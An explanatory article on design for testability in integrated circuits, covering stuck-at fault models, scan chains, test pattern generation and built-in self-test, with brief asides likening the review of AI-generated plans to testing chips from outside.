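# Design for testability and observability, in engineered systems and in AI-generated plans

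## Why some systems cannot be checked from outside

Design for testability means adding features to a design that make the finished product easier to test. The term comes from electronics, where it covers the extra wiring and logic that let a tester set and read values deep inside a chip. Most of these features do nothing for the customer, and they take up space and cost money, but manufacturers include them because sorting good chips from bad would otherwise cost too much. As chips grow more complex, outside probes reach less of what is inside, and *Design for testability*, an overview by the engineering society IEEE, concludes that testing purely from outside quickly becomes infeasible.

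Testability loosely means how easy a system is to test, and more exactly, how likely the system is to reveal a fault under test if it has one. Even a very small circuit can show why that likelihood can be low.

### One circuit, two gates

The circuit has three inputs, A, B and C, and one output, Y. A and B feed an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. An internal wire, G, carries the result to an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one of its inputs is 1. The OR gate combines G with C to produce Y. A tester can set A, B and C and read Y, but cannot set or read G directly.

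Now suppose a speck of dust has shorted G to ground during manufacture, so that G carries 0 whatever the AND gate does. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, supply the standard vocabulary for what can follow. The short is a fault, meaning the flaw itself. A wrong inner state that it causes is an error, and a wrong outward result is a failure. A fault need not produce an error, and an error need not produce a failure:

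| A, B, C | G, sound circuit | G, faulty circuit | Y, sound circuit | Y, faulty circuit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dormant fault |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | error, no failure |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | failure |

With A and B at 0, G would carry 0 even without the fault. With all three inputs at 1, G carries the wrong value, but C holds Y at 1, so the output is still correct. Only one of the eight possible input patterns, 1, 1, 0, exposes the fault, so a tester who tried the other seven would pass a broken circuit.

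A test consists of inputs chosen in advance and a judgement on the output. The oracle is whatever makes that judgement. For this circuit, a handwritten list of correct outputs is enough.

The pattern 1, 1, 0 works because it meets two conditions that Breuer and Carlan (1982) set out for any test of a fault on an inner line, in *State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits*, a survey for the US Air Force. The test must set the line to a value that provokes the fault. Here A and B are 1, so G should be 1. The test must also carry the resulting error to an output. Here C is 0, so Y depends only on G.

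Each condition corresponds to a property of the circuit. Controllability is how easily a tester can put a given inner part of a system into a chosen state. Observability is how easily someone can learn the inner state from outside measurements. G is fairly controllable, since two inputs fix it, but it is observable only while C is 0. If there are fifty more gates between G and the nearest output, each may impose its own condition, and some of these will conflict. A designer can avoid this problem by running an extra wire from G to a pin, which makes G a test point, a place where a tester can set or read a value.

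### The stuck-at fault

Dust on a wire is one of many possible defects. Lam (1982), in *LSI/VLSI Design for Testability Analysis and General Approach*, estimated that a single two-input AND gate can have up to 30, which makes 300,000 for a chip of 10,000 gates. Engineers therefore write tests against a fault model, an explicit list of the ways they assume a system can fail, rather than a separate test for each defect.

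The most widely used fault model for chips covers only one kind of fault, a single wire stuck permanently at 0 or 1. The two-gate circuit has five wires (A, B, C, G and Y) and so ten possible stuck-at faults. Four input patterns, given as values of A, B and C, detect all ten: (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first pattern alone detects four of them, because A, B, G or Y stuck at 0 would each change the output from 1 to 0. McDermott (2018), in *Introduction to Design For Testability (DFT) & Manufacturing Test*, a University of Texas lecture, works through a circuit with four inputs and eight wires, where six of the sixteen input patterns detect every stuck-at fault. The advantage grows with circuit size, because the number of stuck-at faults increases in proportion to the number of wires, while each added input doubles the number of possible patterns.

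The model was at first a fair description of real defects. Fritzemeier, Hawkins and Soden (1991), in *CMOS IC Fault Models, Physical Defect Coverage, and IDDQ Testing*, trace it to tests that Eldred devised in 1959 for circuits of diodes and vacuum tubes. In those circuits, and in early integrated circuits, a short to the power supply or a broken connection made a wire appear stuck. CMOS, the transistor technology that later took over, behaves differently. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, where Fritzemeier and Soden worked, found that a CMOS gate with a broken input connection usually acted like a slow gate, and that some chips with such breaks still ran at millions of cycles per second.

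Patel (2005), in *Stuck-At Fault*, defends the stuck-at model but insists that it is an abstraction, not a description of physical defects. Tests for stuck wires also catch many defects they were not designed to find. If two neighbouring wires have shorted together, each time a test exercises one of them there is a roughly even chance that the other carries the opposite value, which exposes the short. If the test set exercises a wire ten times, the chance of missing the short falls to about one in 1,024. This estimate assumes that the short produces a clean wrong value. In simulations Patel cites of shorts between gate outputs on three benchmark circuits, stuck-at tests caught at least 97 percent of the shorts with no resistance but less than 4 percent of those with a resistance of 2,000 ohms.

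### What memory does

The two gates store nothing. Engineers call such a circuit combinational, and Breuer and Carlan point out that a tester can simply apply every possible pattern to one with up to about 32 inputs. Most useful chips also contain storage cells, so their output depends on what happened earlier as well as on present inputs. With *m* inputs and *n* storage cells, the number of cases rises to 2^(m+n). Lam gives the example of a chip with 40 inputs and 140 storage cells, small even for 1982. Testing it exhaustively at ten million patterns a second would take more than 10^39 years.

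A good fault model lets testers use far fewer patterns than exhaustive testing would, but memory makes even a single fault hard to reach. For example, a 32-bit counter deep inside a chip might have one input that adds 1 to the count, and a fault that shows only when all 32 bits are 1. The tester knows which value triggers the fault but cannot apply it directly. The only way to reach it from zero is to count up, which takes about 2^32 (4.29 billion) steps, or about 43 seconds at 100 million steps a second (100 MHz). For a 64-bit counter at the same speed, it would take about 5,800 years.

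Testing for just one fault on one copy of the chip takes forty-three seconds, on equipment that McDermott prices at one to two million dollars. Someone also has to find the test sequence. An engineer who knows that the block is a counter can see the sequence at once, but a program that generates tests from the wiring must discover a chain of billions of steps, and less orderly circuits may have no pattern for an engineer to recognize.

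Breuer and Carlan propose splitting the counter into four eight-bit stages, each with its own external input. This reduces the longest count from 4.29 billion to 256 but requires four extra control inputs. Scan chains go further by loading the full count directly into the storage cells.

Memory causes a second problem, because the tester may not know the system's initial state. IBM ran into this in the 1960s, when it was about to ship its System/360 computers. Edward Eichelberger, who managed a computing group there, describes what happened in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Dr. Edward B. Eichelberger* (2014). The computers' circuit cards contained feedback loops, in which a signal returns to its own source and so holds a value. Testers compared the cards' outputs with those a simulator had predicted, and every card failed.

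The cards were mostly fine, but the simulator's predictions, which served as the test oracle, were unreliable. Nobody knew what values the loops held at power-on, and when two signals raced each other around a loop, the simulator could predict one result while the card settled on another. Eichelberger had the simulator pass every changing input through a third value, X, for "unknown", on its way between 0 and 1. Any output that depended on the winner of a race then came out as unknown and no longer counted against the card. The cards passed the next day, though the method was cautious and also discarded some good tests.

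### Three questions that a test can answer

The statement that a chip "passed its tests" is ambiguous, because the tests may check whether the design is right, whether this particular copy matches the design, or whether the copy still works after some time in use.

Stuck-at tests check whether a manufactured chip matches its design, and very little else. NASA's guide to custom chips for spacecraft gives the example of another counter. Stuck-at tests can confirm that its wiring matches the schematic, but they can't show whether the engineer who drew the schematic remembered to handle the overflow when the count reaches 64K. Checking that requires functional tests, which people have to derive from the counter's purpose.

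Intel had shipped more than a million Pentium processors before anyone noticed the FDIV bug, an error in the chip's division logic. McDermott, who puts the cost of the recall at well over $450 million, asks students whether this was a verification problem or a testing problem. It was a verification problem, because the chips were accurate copies of a flawed design and every one would have passed a perfect manufacturing test.

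Chip makers try to verify a design before production, largely by simulation, and on many chips this work takes more than 60 percent of the design effort. Manufacturing test comes afterwards and has the narrower job of finding defective copies. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so the maker must test every copy. Testing early saves money because, by McDermott's figures, finding a bad part costs between one and ten cents on the wafer and between $100 and $1,000 once a customer has it.

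Testing for physical faults is tractable because the oracle, the source of expected outputs, is easy to obtain. As Avižienis and colleagues explain, those outputs come from a simulation of the design or from a known good copy, a "golden unit". In tests for design mistakes, the usual reference is the specification, which someone has to interpret. Hardware testers look mainly for production faults, while software testers look only for development faults, since copying a program rarely damages it.

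A working chip can fail as it wears. Lam lists metal that migrates along the wires and contamination by stray ions among the causes. The chip can still be checked against a trusted design, but it is usually far from test equipment by then, so it needs a built-in way to test itself. IEEE describes periodic self-tests during operation as essential in safety-critical uses.

In practice, it can be hard to tell a bad design from a bad production line, especially when a new chip fails completely. Eichelberger told the Computer History Museum about a chip of 5,000 circuits of which not one copy worked. A wrong guess about the cause would have put the wrong people to work on the problem. Within 24 hours, a diagnostic group found five defects, three in the masks (the stencils that print the circuit onto silicon) and two in the design. Eichelberger believed IBM would have cancelled the project without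 this diagnosis.

### How testing became the designer's job

Engineers built test switches and probe points into equipment long before the practice had a name, but circuits became much harder to test in the 1970s. According to O'Reilly's *Introduction to Testable Design*, a textbook chapter, a circuit package from before 1970 had perhaps one gate for every two or three pins, so a tester could reach nearly everything. By 1980 there were about 20 gates for each pin. The cost of each circuit fell sharply, but the share spent on testing kept rising, mainly because testers could no longer control or observe the inner wires.

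The old division of labour was, in the chapter's words, "we design it, you build and test it". By the end of the decade, designers in many companies had taken full responsibility for testing. In 1975 Phillip Writer, of the Naval Electronics Laboratory Center in San Diego, coined the term "design for testability" as the title of a paper. That year, according to NASA, Nippon Electric introduced a technique it called scan path.

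IBM was working on a similar scheme under Eichelberger, and designers there resisted it mostly because its rules limited how they could build and clock every storage cell, not because they doubted it would work. Clocking was the part of the work they enjoyed most, and whoever controlled the clocks controlled the design of the machine. IBM's laboratory in Endicott, New York, brought two corporate audits against the rules in an attempt to stop them. At other sites, designers would not follow the rules because no equipment existed to test such chips, and equipment makers would not build any because there were no such chips to test. Eichelberger told the Computer History Museum that it took something close to corporate edicts to end this deadlock. Designers accepted the scheme once it had proved useful for finding faults as well as for sorting chips.

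A person who reviews an AI-generated plan, say for moving a hospital's records to a new database, is in much the same position as those chip testers. The reviewer sees the request and the plan but not the assumptions and intermediate results between them, and an error in one of these may have no visible effect in the cases the reviewer considers. Chip makers solved this problem by redesigning chips so that testers could reach their internal state. Could reviewers likewise require an AI planner to write plans with places where someone can set or read a value and compare it with a prediction, even though no golden unit exists for a plan?

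## Scan chains

A scan chain lets a tester write to and read from a chip's storage cells through two or three pins. At each tick of the chip's clock, an ordinary storage cell copies the value on its single data input and holds it until the next tick. A scan cell adds a switch, or multiplexer, in front of that input to select either data from the chip's own logic or the output of the neighbouring scan cell. One control signal, scan enable, sets the switches in all the cells at once.

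When scan enable is 0, the chip works normally. When it is 1, each cell copies the value of the cell before it at every clock tick, so the stored values move one place along the chain. A new value enters the first cell from the scan-in pin, and the value in the last cell appears at the scan-out pin.

### One test, tick by tick

Suppose the two-gate circuit from the previous section is buried inside a chip. Its output Y is 1 when A and B are both 1, or when C is 1. A, B and C are now storage cells, linked in that order from scan-in to scan-out. In normal operation, cell A stores Y, while cells B and C store values from other parts of the chip, both 0 in this example. Wire G, between the two gates, may be stuck at 0, and only the pattern A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 exposes that fault.

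| Tick | Scan enable | Bit entering | A, B, C after the tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, ?, ? |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, ? |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0 | none | Y, 0, 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1, Y, 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1, Y |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The bit for the farthest cell must enter first, so the tester sends 0, 1, 1. After three ticks the pattern is in place. The tester then switches scan enable to 0 for one tick, and cell A captures Y, which is 1 in a working circuit and 0 if G is stuck. Two more shifts carry that bit to cell C, where the tester reads it at the scan-out pin and compares it with the simulated value. The next pattern, 0, 0, 1, follows the old response down the chain and is ready after tick 7. Unloading one test takes no extra time because the next one loads during the same ticks.

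A scan chain can itself be broken, so testers check it first. The usual method, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore County lecture notes *Design for Testability and Scan*, is to shift the repeating sequence 00110011 through the whole chain. This makes every cell hold a 0, hold a 1, and change in each direction, which exposes most or all of the stuck-at faults in the shifting path.

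### A circuit without memory

The software that writes the tests treats the output of every scan cell as an extra input pin and the input of every scan cell as an extra output pin. The logic between these pins is combinational, meaning it has no memory, so one pattern is enough to test for any given detectable fault.

With a scan chain, a tester can test the 32-bit counter from the previous section in 65 ticks by shifting in 32 ones, running one normal tick and shifting out the result. At the same clock speed, this takes less than a microsecond, compared with 43 seconds of counting. The 64-bit version, which would have taken 5,800 years, needs 129 ticks. The counter has as many possible states as before, but all of them are now equally easy to reach.

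UMBC compares testing with and without scan on a small counter, which has two storage cells and cycles through the states 00, 01 and 10. The circuit has 42 possible stuck-at faults. Without scan, a test generator produced 35 patterns that detected 36 of them, and the other six were untestable. With scan, 12 patterns for the logic and a check of the scan chain took 44 clock cycles in total and detected every fault, including one in the added switches.

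Scan didn't shorten the test in this case, but it did reach the six remaining faults. The drawback is that a scan chain can load state 11, which the counter never enters in normal use. If no sequence of normal inputs can expose a fault, a chip with that fault may work perfectly well, but the scan test will still reject it. *Design for Testability* (Abraham, 2020), a University of Texas lecture, lists a related complaint from processor makers that scan tests of a chip's speed exercise "false paths", routes through the logic that no signal takes in normal operation.

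### Generating the tests

Engineers call the software an automatic test pattern generator. One way to build it is to model two copies of the circuit, one sound and one with the fault, and search for a set of inputs that, fed to both, makes their outputs differ. In the example, the sound circuit computes (A AND B) OR C. With G stuck at 0, the faulty one computes just C. The two differ only when A and B are both 1 and C is 0, so the test pattern for A, B, C is 1, 1, 0.

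For a large circuit, the same question becomes a long logical formula, and the generator looks for values that make it true. *Efficient Generation of Test Patterns Using Boolean Difference* (Larrabee, 1990) introduced this approach when most generators searched a model of the circuit directly.

Scan removes the difficulty that comes from memory, but finding a test can still be very hard in the worst case. Ibarra and Sahni (1975), in *Polynomially Complete Fault Detection Problems*, proved that deciding whether a test exists for a single fault is NP-complete, even in a circuit without memory. The problem belongs to the same family as the travelling salesman problem. A method that was fast on every case of one problem in the family would yield a fast method for all of them, and nobody has found such a method.

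Generating tests becomes difficult when a signal branches and the branches later meet again. Suppose a test needs two gates to output 1, and one of them needs wire X at 1 while the other needs X at 0. The generator may reach this conflict only after setting dozens of other values, and then has to go back and try again. Fujiwara (1990) showed in *Computational Complexity of Controllability/Observability Problems for Combinational Circuits* that test generation stays NP-complete even for circuits with only AND and OR gates and no wire that branches more than two ways. But if no branches rejoin, the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of wires.

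Fujiwara also analyzes separately the two conditions a test must meet, which are controlling a wire and observing it. In a circuit made only of AND and OR gates, controlling a wire is trivial, since setting every input to 1 sets every wire to 1, and setting every input to 0 sets every wire to 0. Deciding whether a tester can observe a wire from outside is NP-complete even in these circuits.

Real circuits rarely come near the worst case for test generation. Prasad, Chong and Keutzer (1999), in *Why is ATPG easy?*, ran a test generator on two standard collections of benchmark circuits, which produced 11,000 search problems, some with more than 15,000 variables. The generator solved over 90 percent of them in less than a hundredth of a second each. On the rest, the time grew roughly with the cube of the problem's size, which is manageable.

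Prasad and colleagues base their explanation on how the circuit is wired. If all the gates are laid out in a row and the row is cut at some point, the generator's decisions on the left can affect the right only through the wires that cross the cut. Five variables on the left can be fixed in 32 ways, but if only one wire crosses, those 32 ways leave only a few different problems on the right, and the generator needs to solve each of them only once. The worst-case time rises steeply with the largest number of wires crossing any cut, and much more gently with the number of gates. They argue that for a large class of practical circuits, engineers can find a row in which the number of crossing wires stays small. A random tangle of gates would have no such row, but designers build circuits from parts with limited connections between them.

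The generator still fails to find tests for some faults. In *Design for Testability for Complete Test Coverage*, Motohara and Fujiwara ran their generator on three memory-free circuits of between 1,165 and 2,592 gates, and set it to abandon a fault after 100 backtracks. It abandoned 45, 24 and 30 faults, which left coverage at 98.3 percent for one circuit and 99.6 percent for the other two. They then added about ten test points at places where the generator got stuck, and coverage rose to 100 percent.

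That 100 percent includes only faults that a test could in principle detect. Breuer and Carlan describe circuits in which designers add a gate only to suppress a brief false pulse. The gate never changes the settled output, so no test can detect that it is stuck, and a test generator can waste a lot of time searching for such a test.

Chips have also kept growing. In 2008, Drechsler, Eggersglüß and colleagues reported in *On Acceleration of SAT-Based ATPG for Industrial Designs* that the classical search algorithms had reached their limit on industrial circuits. They turned to the formula-based method because general-purpose programs for solving logical formulas had greatly improved.

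### How long a scan test takes

Each pattern needs one shift for every cell in the chain and one normal tick. The last response then needs another full set of shifts to get out:

ticks = (patterns + 1) × chain length + patterns

If a chip has 100,000 scan cells in a single chain, a test with 2,000 patterns takes 2,001 × 100,000 + 2,000 clock ticks, or about 200 million. At 50 million ticks a second (50 MHz), that takes 4 seconds. Only 2,000 of those ticks test the logic, and the rest move bits through the chain.

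If the designer splits the cells into 100 chains of 1,000 and the tester shifts them all at once, the total falls to about 2 million ticks, or 0.04 seconds. The chains should be equally long, because the longest one sets the time. A tester that costs $1.5 million and runs without a break for five years costs about a cent a second, before wages and electricity. At that rate, the four seconds needed for a single chain add about four cents to the cost of every chip, while 100 chains add about 0.04 cents.

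Using 100 chains requires 100 pins for scan-in and 100 for scan-out. The tester must also store 200 million bits of patterns and as many bits of expected responses. Test compression reduces both the pin count and the stored data. It works because a test for one fault fixes only the values of a few cells near the fault and of those that keep the path to an output open. The generator can fill the other cells with anything. If one bit in a hundred is fixed, only 2 million of the 200 million pattern bits carry information.

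Compression puts a small circuit between the scan-in pins and the chains. Suppose two pins, *p* and *q*, feed three chains. The first chain receives *p*, the second *q*, and the third *p* XOR *q*, which is 1 when the two differ. If the test specifies only two of the three bits at a given tick, some choice of *p* and *q* delivers them. If it specifies all three, *p* and *q* can deliver only four of the eight combinations. When the needed combination isn't one of those four, the generator has to move one of its targets into another pattern, so too much compression lengthens the test it was meant to shorten. Commercial versions feed hundreds of chains from a few pins and reuse bits from earlier ticks, which evens out the demand between ticks that specify many bits and ticks that specify few.

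At the output end, XOR gates merge many chains into a few scan-out pins. A single wrong bit flips the merged bit, so the tester detects it, but two wrong bits merged into the same output bit cancel out and go undetected. An unpredictable signal, represented by the X that Eichelberger introduced, does more damage because it makes any XOR that includes it unpredictable too. One cell that powers up in a random state can therefore hide the results of every chain that shares its pin. Designers have to keep such values out of the chains or add logic that blocks a chain while an X passes through. Built-in self-test goes further by generating the test patterns on the chip itself.

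### From Williams and Angell to full scan

Engineers linked storage cells for testing before anyone published a full description of the method. Breuer and Carlan credit the first complete description to Williams and Angell's *Enhancing Testability of Large-Scale Integrated Circuits via Test Points and Additional Logic* (1973). Williams and Angell wrote that testing chips at manufacture was a growing problem, especially when testers had to set and check a circuit's stored state.

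IBM's version, level-sensitive scan design (LSSD), became the best known. Eichelberger and a different Williams, T. W. Williams, presented it in *A Logic Design Structure for LSI Testability* (1977) as two nearly independent ideas, the scan chain and the requirement that the circuit work correctly however quickly or slowly its signals rise, fall and travel.

The second idea makes the first more reliable. In a simple chain, each cell must copy its neighbour's old value before the neighbour changes. If the clock signal reaches one cell late, that cell copies the new value and a bit disappears from the chain. An LSSD cell prevents this with two latches, which are stores that follow their input while their clock is on. Clock A moves a bit from the neighbouring cell into the first latch. After A switches off, clock B moves the bit to the second latch. Since A and B are never on together, no bit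 can run through two cells in one step. In normal operation, a third clock, C, loads the first latch with data from the chip's own logic.

The method works only if designers follow rules about clocks. The tester must be able to control every clock from the chip's pins, no clock may feed a data input, and no two clocks may be combined in an AND gate. IBM's own designers resisted rules like these.

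Some firms converted only some of a chip's storage cells, an approach called partial scan. The designer mainly has to choose cells whose conversion breaks every feedback loop. Without loops, data flows one way through the remaining cells, and a tester can get a value to any of them in a few ticks. The lecture slides for the textbook *VLSI Test Principles and Architectures* define the "sequential depth" of such a circuit as the largest number of ticks needed to control and observe its unconverted cells. A full-scan circuit has a depth of zero because it has no unconverted cells.

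Partial scan takes less area than full scan and slows the chip less, but test generation takes longer, coverage may be lower, and the chip is harder to debug. Industry used partial scan for a long time before full scan took over, and designers still often leave a few cells unscanned on the paths where speed matters most.

Fujitsu avoided shifting data through a long chain by using random-access scan, which gives each cell an address, like a location in a computer's memory. The tester can then change one cell without disturbing the others. According to NASA, this takes three or four extra gates per cell and 10 to 20 pins, or six pins if the address enters one bit at a time. Most of the industry kept scan chains, which need far fewer pins.

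### What it costs

Breuer and Carlan put the extra logic for LSSD at 5 to 10 percent of a comparable design without it. The figure varies partly because the second latch serves only for testing in some LSSD designs, while in others it also stores data in normal operation, so less of it counts as overhead. The extra silicon raises the cost of each chip because fewer of the larger chips fit on a wafer and each is more likely to be hit by dust.

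A basic scan design needs only one new pin, for scan enable, because scan-in and scan-out can share pins that the chip already uses for other signals.

The switch in front of each cell also slows the chip, because every signal passes through one on its way into storage. Abraham reports that in the PowerPC 603, a processor from IBM and Motorola, an extra input on a similar switch, which let the chip test its own memories, added less than 100 picoseconds. Those memory tests ran at 80 MHz, where one tick lasts 12,500 picoseconds, so the delay was under 1 percent of a tick. On a faster chip, the same delay would be a larger share. Designers can avoid the delay by giving the scan path its own clock instead of a switch, but then they must run a second clock wire to every cell.

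The power used during a scan test depends heavily on the contents of the test patterns. In normal use, many cells hold the same value for long periods, and designers save energy by switching off the clock to idle parts of the chip. During a shift, every cell needs its clock. If the generator has filled the unimportant bits at random, about half the cells change value at each tick (some 50,000 on the 100,000-cell chip), along with much of the logic connected to them. This much switching can overheat a defect-free chip or lower its supply voltage until it gives wrong answers.

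Testers can shift more slowly, which lengthens the test. The generator can instead fill the unimportant bits with repeats of the last important one, so fewer cells change. Random filling, however, sometimes exposes defects that the generator did not target.

Shifting also puts a chip into states that its designers never planned for. Many chips have buses, which are shared wires that several circuits can drive, and the logic normally ensures that only one does so at a time. While arbitrary bits move through the control cells, two circuits may try to drive the bus to opposite values. The slides for *VLSI Test Principles and Architectures* recommend extra logic that keeps one driver on and the others off whenever scan enable is 1. Scan design requires many such fixes, most of them small.

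In 1982 Breuer and Carlan considered LSSD unsuitable for designs with more than a few hundred storage cells, because serial access would take too long. Using multiple chains removed most of that limit. Designers kept large memory blocks, which were part of Breuer and Carlan's concern, out of the chains and tested them separately. The PowerPC 603, for example, used LSSD for its logic and built-in self-test for its large memories.

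The older methods had also stopped improving. According to the slides for *VLSI Test Principles and Architectures*, hand-written tests checked by simulation reached only about 80 percent coverage in the 1980s, and adding test points wherever a circuit looked hard to test rarely raised coverage much above 90 percent. Scan follows fixed rules, so software can do nearly all the work. It replaces each storage cell with a scan cell, joins the cells into chains, reorders them to shorten the wires, and generates the tests. This usually happens after the designers have verified that the circuit works.

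This mattered more as chips grew. *What DFT Can Do for Your Products*, an article in the trade magazine Electronic Design, reported that the chips IBM made for other companies had reached an average of 1.3 million gates, with some above 5 million, while the time available to design them had not increased. No one could write tests for such chips by hand on that schedule. Even with scan, some chips pass every scan test and still fail in use.

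### Finding the fault as well as the bad chip

A failed test rejects a chip, but the combination of tests that fail can also point to the cause. Engineers collect these combinations in a fault dictionary, which lists the failures that each fault would produce. The previous section gave four patterns that detect all ten stuck-at faults in the two-gate circuit. Their dictionary is short:

| Patterns that fail (A, B, C) | Possible stuck-at faults |
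|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 only | A, B or G at 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 only | A at 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 only | B at 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 only | C at 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1 | Y at 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0 | C, G or Y at 1 |

Six different results separate ten faults into groups of three or fewer. No test on this circuit could distinguish A stuck at 0 from B or G stuck at 0, because each fault forces the AND gate's output to 0. On a large chip, scan narrows the search further. Each cell captures the output of a limited group of gates, so the position of a wrong bit in the chain shows which group to examine. If many chips fail at the same place, the cause is more likely the design or a mask than a speck of dust.

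Scan also helps when a new chip produces wrong results for unknown reasons. Engineers can run it to a chosen tick, stop the clock, shift out the whole stored state and compare it with a simulation stopped at the same tick. If the state is correct at tick 1,000 and wrong at tick 2,000, they can try 1,500 next and keep halving the interval, which will identify the first tick with a wrong state in ten runs. This assumes that the chip fails the same way on every run. Reading the state normally overwrites it, but the tester can send each bit back into scan-in as it leaves, so the chip can continue from where it stopped.

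The computer maker Sperry Univac developed a design called scan/set, which adds a separate line of 64 cells to a chip. The cells copy values from 64 points inside the chip while it runs at full speed, then shift them out. This shows much less of the chip's state than a full chain does. With either method, anyone who can reach the pins can see what a tester sees, which makes scan access a security weakness in chips that store secret keys.

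## Built-in self-test

Scan gives a tester access to a chip's inner state, but an expensive machine at the pins still has to supply the patterns and check the responses. Built-in self-test (BIST) moves both jobs onto the chip. *A Tutorial on Built-In Self-Test* (Agrawal, Kime and Saluja, 1993) lists the blocks a designer has to add around the circuit under test: a pattern generator that feeds it inputs, a response analyzer that checks its outputs, and a controller that starts the test and reports the result.

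Designers use a small circuit that generates patterns as the test runs, and another that reduces all the responses to a few dozen bits. This avoids storing the scan patterns and all the correct responses in memory on the chip. For the 100,000-cell chip in the previous section, the patterns alone would fill 200 million bits.

### Fifteen patterns from four cells

Most pattern generators are linear feedback shift registers, short rows of storage cells whose bits move one place at each clock tick. The bit shifted out of the end determines whether some of the others flip.

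Take four cells and the following rule. At each tick, every bit moves one place to the left and a 0 enters on the right. If the bit that dropped off the left end was a 1, the first and last bits then flip. From 0001, the register goes through 15 states before it returns to its start:

0001, 0010, 0100, 1000, 1001, 1011, 1111, 0111, 1110, 0101, 1010, 1101, 0011, 0110, 1100

Every four-bit pattern appears except 0000, which the register could never leave. The order looks haphazard, but the same starting state always gives the same sequence, so engineers call the patterns pseudorandom. They can therefore repeat a test exactly. If the first three cells supply inputs A, B and C of the two-gate circuit, the pattern 1, 1, 0 appears at steps 12 and 15. It is the only pattern that exposes wire G stuck at 0.

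The length of the cycle depends on which bits flip. If all four flipped, the register would go 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000, 1111 and back to 0001. Agrawal and colleagues explain the difference with polynomials whose coefficients are 0 or 1. The four bits are the coefficients of x^3, x^2, x and 1. Shifting left multiplies the polynomial by x, and the flips reduce the result to its remainder after division by a fixed polynomial. That fixed polynomial is x^4 + x^3 + 1 for the 15-state register and x^4 + x^3 + x^2 + x + 1 for the five-state register. Dividing x^5 by the second polynomial leaves a remainder of 1, so the cycle closes after five steps. A register with *n* cells visits all 2^n − 1 nonzero states only if its polynomial is "primitive", which means that the powers of x run through every nonzero remainder before they repeat.

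A circuit with up to about 25 inputs can receive every possible pattern this way, since 2^25 patterns take a third of a second at 100 MHz. For wider circuits, designers either split the logic into smaller blocks or apply only a sample of the patterns, typically 1,000 to 10 million.

The register can sit at the circuit's inputs and deliver a new pattern at every clock tick, or it can feed scan chains, which is slower. Agrawal and colleagues warn that if neighbouring chains take their bits from neighbouring cells of the register, each chain carries the same bits as the next, shifted by one place, and many combinations never reach logic that draws on both chains. Designers put a network of XOR gates between the register and the chains to prevent this.

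### One signature for the whole test

A similar register can handle the responses. At each tick, the circuit's output bit enters on the right in place of the 0. After the last pattern, the bits left in the register are the circuit's signature, and the chip passes if the signature matches a stored value.

The tutorial demonstrates this on a small circuit with inputs *a*, *b* and *c*. The test applies all eight patterns in counting order, and a sound circuit responds with 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The register here has three cells, starts at 000, and again flips its first and last bits whenever a 1 drops off. The table follows it for a sound circuit and for one whose output is stuck at 1:

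| Pattern | Sound output | Register | Stuck output | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 000 | 1 | 001 |
| 001 | 1 | 001 | 1 | 011 |
| 010 | 0 | 010 | 1 | 111 |
| 011 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 010 |
| 100 | 0 | 101 | 1 | 101 |
| 101 | 1 | 110 | 1 | 110 |
| 110 | 1 | 000 | 1 | 000 |
| 111 | 1 | 001 | 1 | 001 |

The faulty circuit gives four wrong outputs out of eight, yet both registers end at 001. The errors have cancelled out by the fifth pattern, an effect called aliasing, and the registers stay identical from then on.

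Signature analysis, which Hewlett-Packard introduced in the 1970s, is one of several ways to compact a response. A self-test can also count how often the output changes, or count the 1s in it. On this circuit, each method misses a different fault:

| Fault | Output changes | Number of 1s | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 001 |
| *a* stuck at 1 | 3 | 6 | 101 |
| *b* stuck at 1 | 1 | 4 | 010 |
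| Output stuck at 1 | 0 | 8 | 001 |

The risk of aliasing depends on the length of the signature. A response of *m* bits can take 2^m values, and the register spreads them evenly over the 2^n possible *n*-bit signatures, so 2^(m−n) responses share each signature. Only one response with the right signature is correct, and the others alias. In the example, 31 of the 255 possible wrong responses would pass, or about one in eight. As the test gets longer, this fraction approaches 2^−n, which is one in 65,536 for a 16-bit signature. Signatures are typically 16 to 64 bits long (Nakamura, Savir and Fujiwara, 2005, *Defect Level vs. Yield and Fault Coverage*).

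This estimate treats all wrong responses as equally likely. Real faults produce some wrong responses much more often than others, and Agrawal and colleagues knew of no reasonable model that connects faults to the wrong responses they produce. An engineer can check whether a particular fault aliases only by simulating it through every pattern, whereas an ordinary simulation can drop a fault as soon as one pattern detects it. In practice, designers rely on a longer signature.

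Unpredictable values do more harm in built-in self-test than in test compression, because one unknown bit spreads into the register's later states and can invalidate the signature of the whole test.

A chip with built-in self-test compares its signature with one that engineers worked out beforehand. If an AI system's plan included a self-check, someone would likewise have to supply the expected answer from outside.

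### Where random patterns fail

An AND gate with 32 inputs outputs 1 only when all 32 are 1. A test can detect that the output is stuck at 0 only by applying that one pattern, and a random pattern has one chance in 2^32 of matching it. A test of a million random patterns has about one chance in 4,300 of including it. With a new pattern at every clock tick, the average wait would be 43 seconds, the same as for the 32-bit counter. If each pattern had to be loaded through a 200-cell scan chain, the wait would be about 2.4 hours. An input stuck at 1 is just as hard to detect, because the test must put a 0 on that input and a 1 on the other 31.

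Designers can make such faults easier to reach by adding test points. Suppose the gate consists of four eight-input AND gates whose outputs feed a final four-input gate. Observation points connect the output of each eight-input gate to the response analyzer. One pattern in 256 reveals whether that gate's output is stuck at 0, whatever the other gates do. Control points place an OR gate on each of the four wires into the final gate, with a random test signal on the OR gate's other input. That signal forces each wire to 1 about half the time, so the final gate receives four 1s about once in 16 patterns. In normal use the test signal stays at 0, and the OR gate adds only a small delay.

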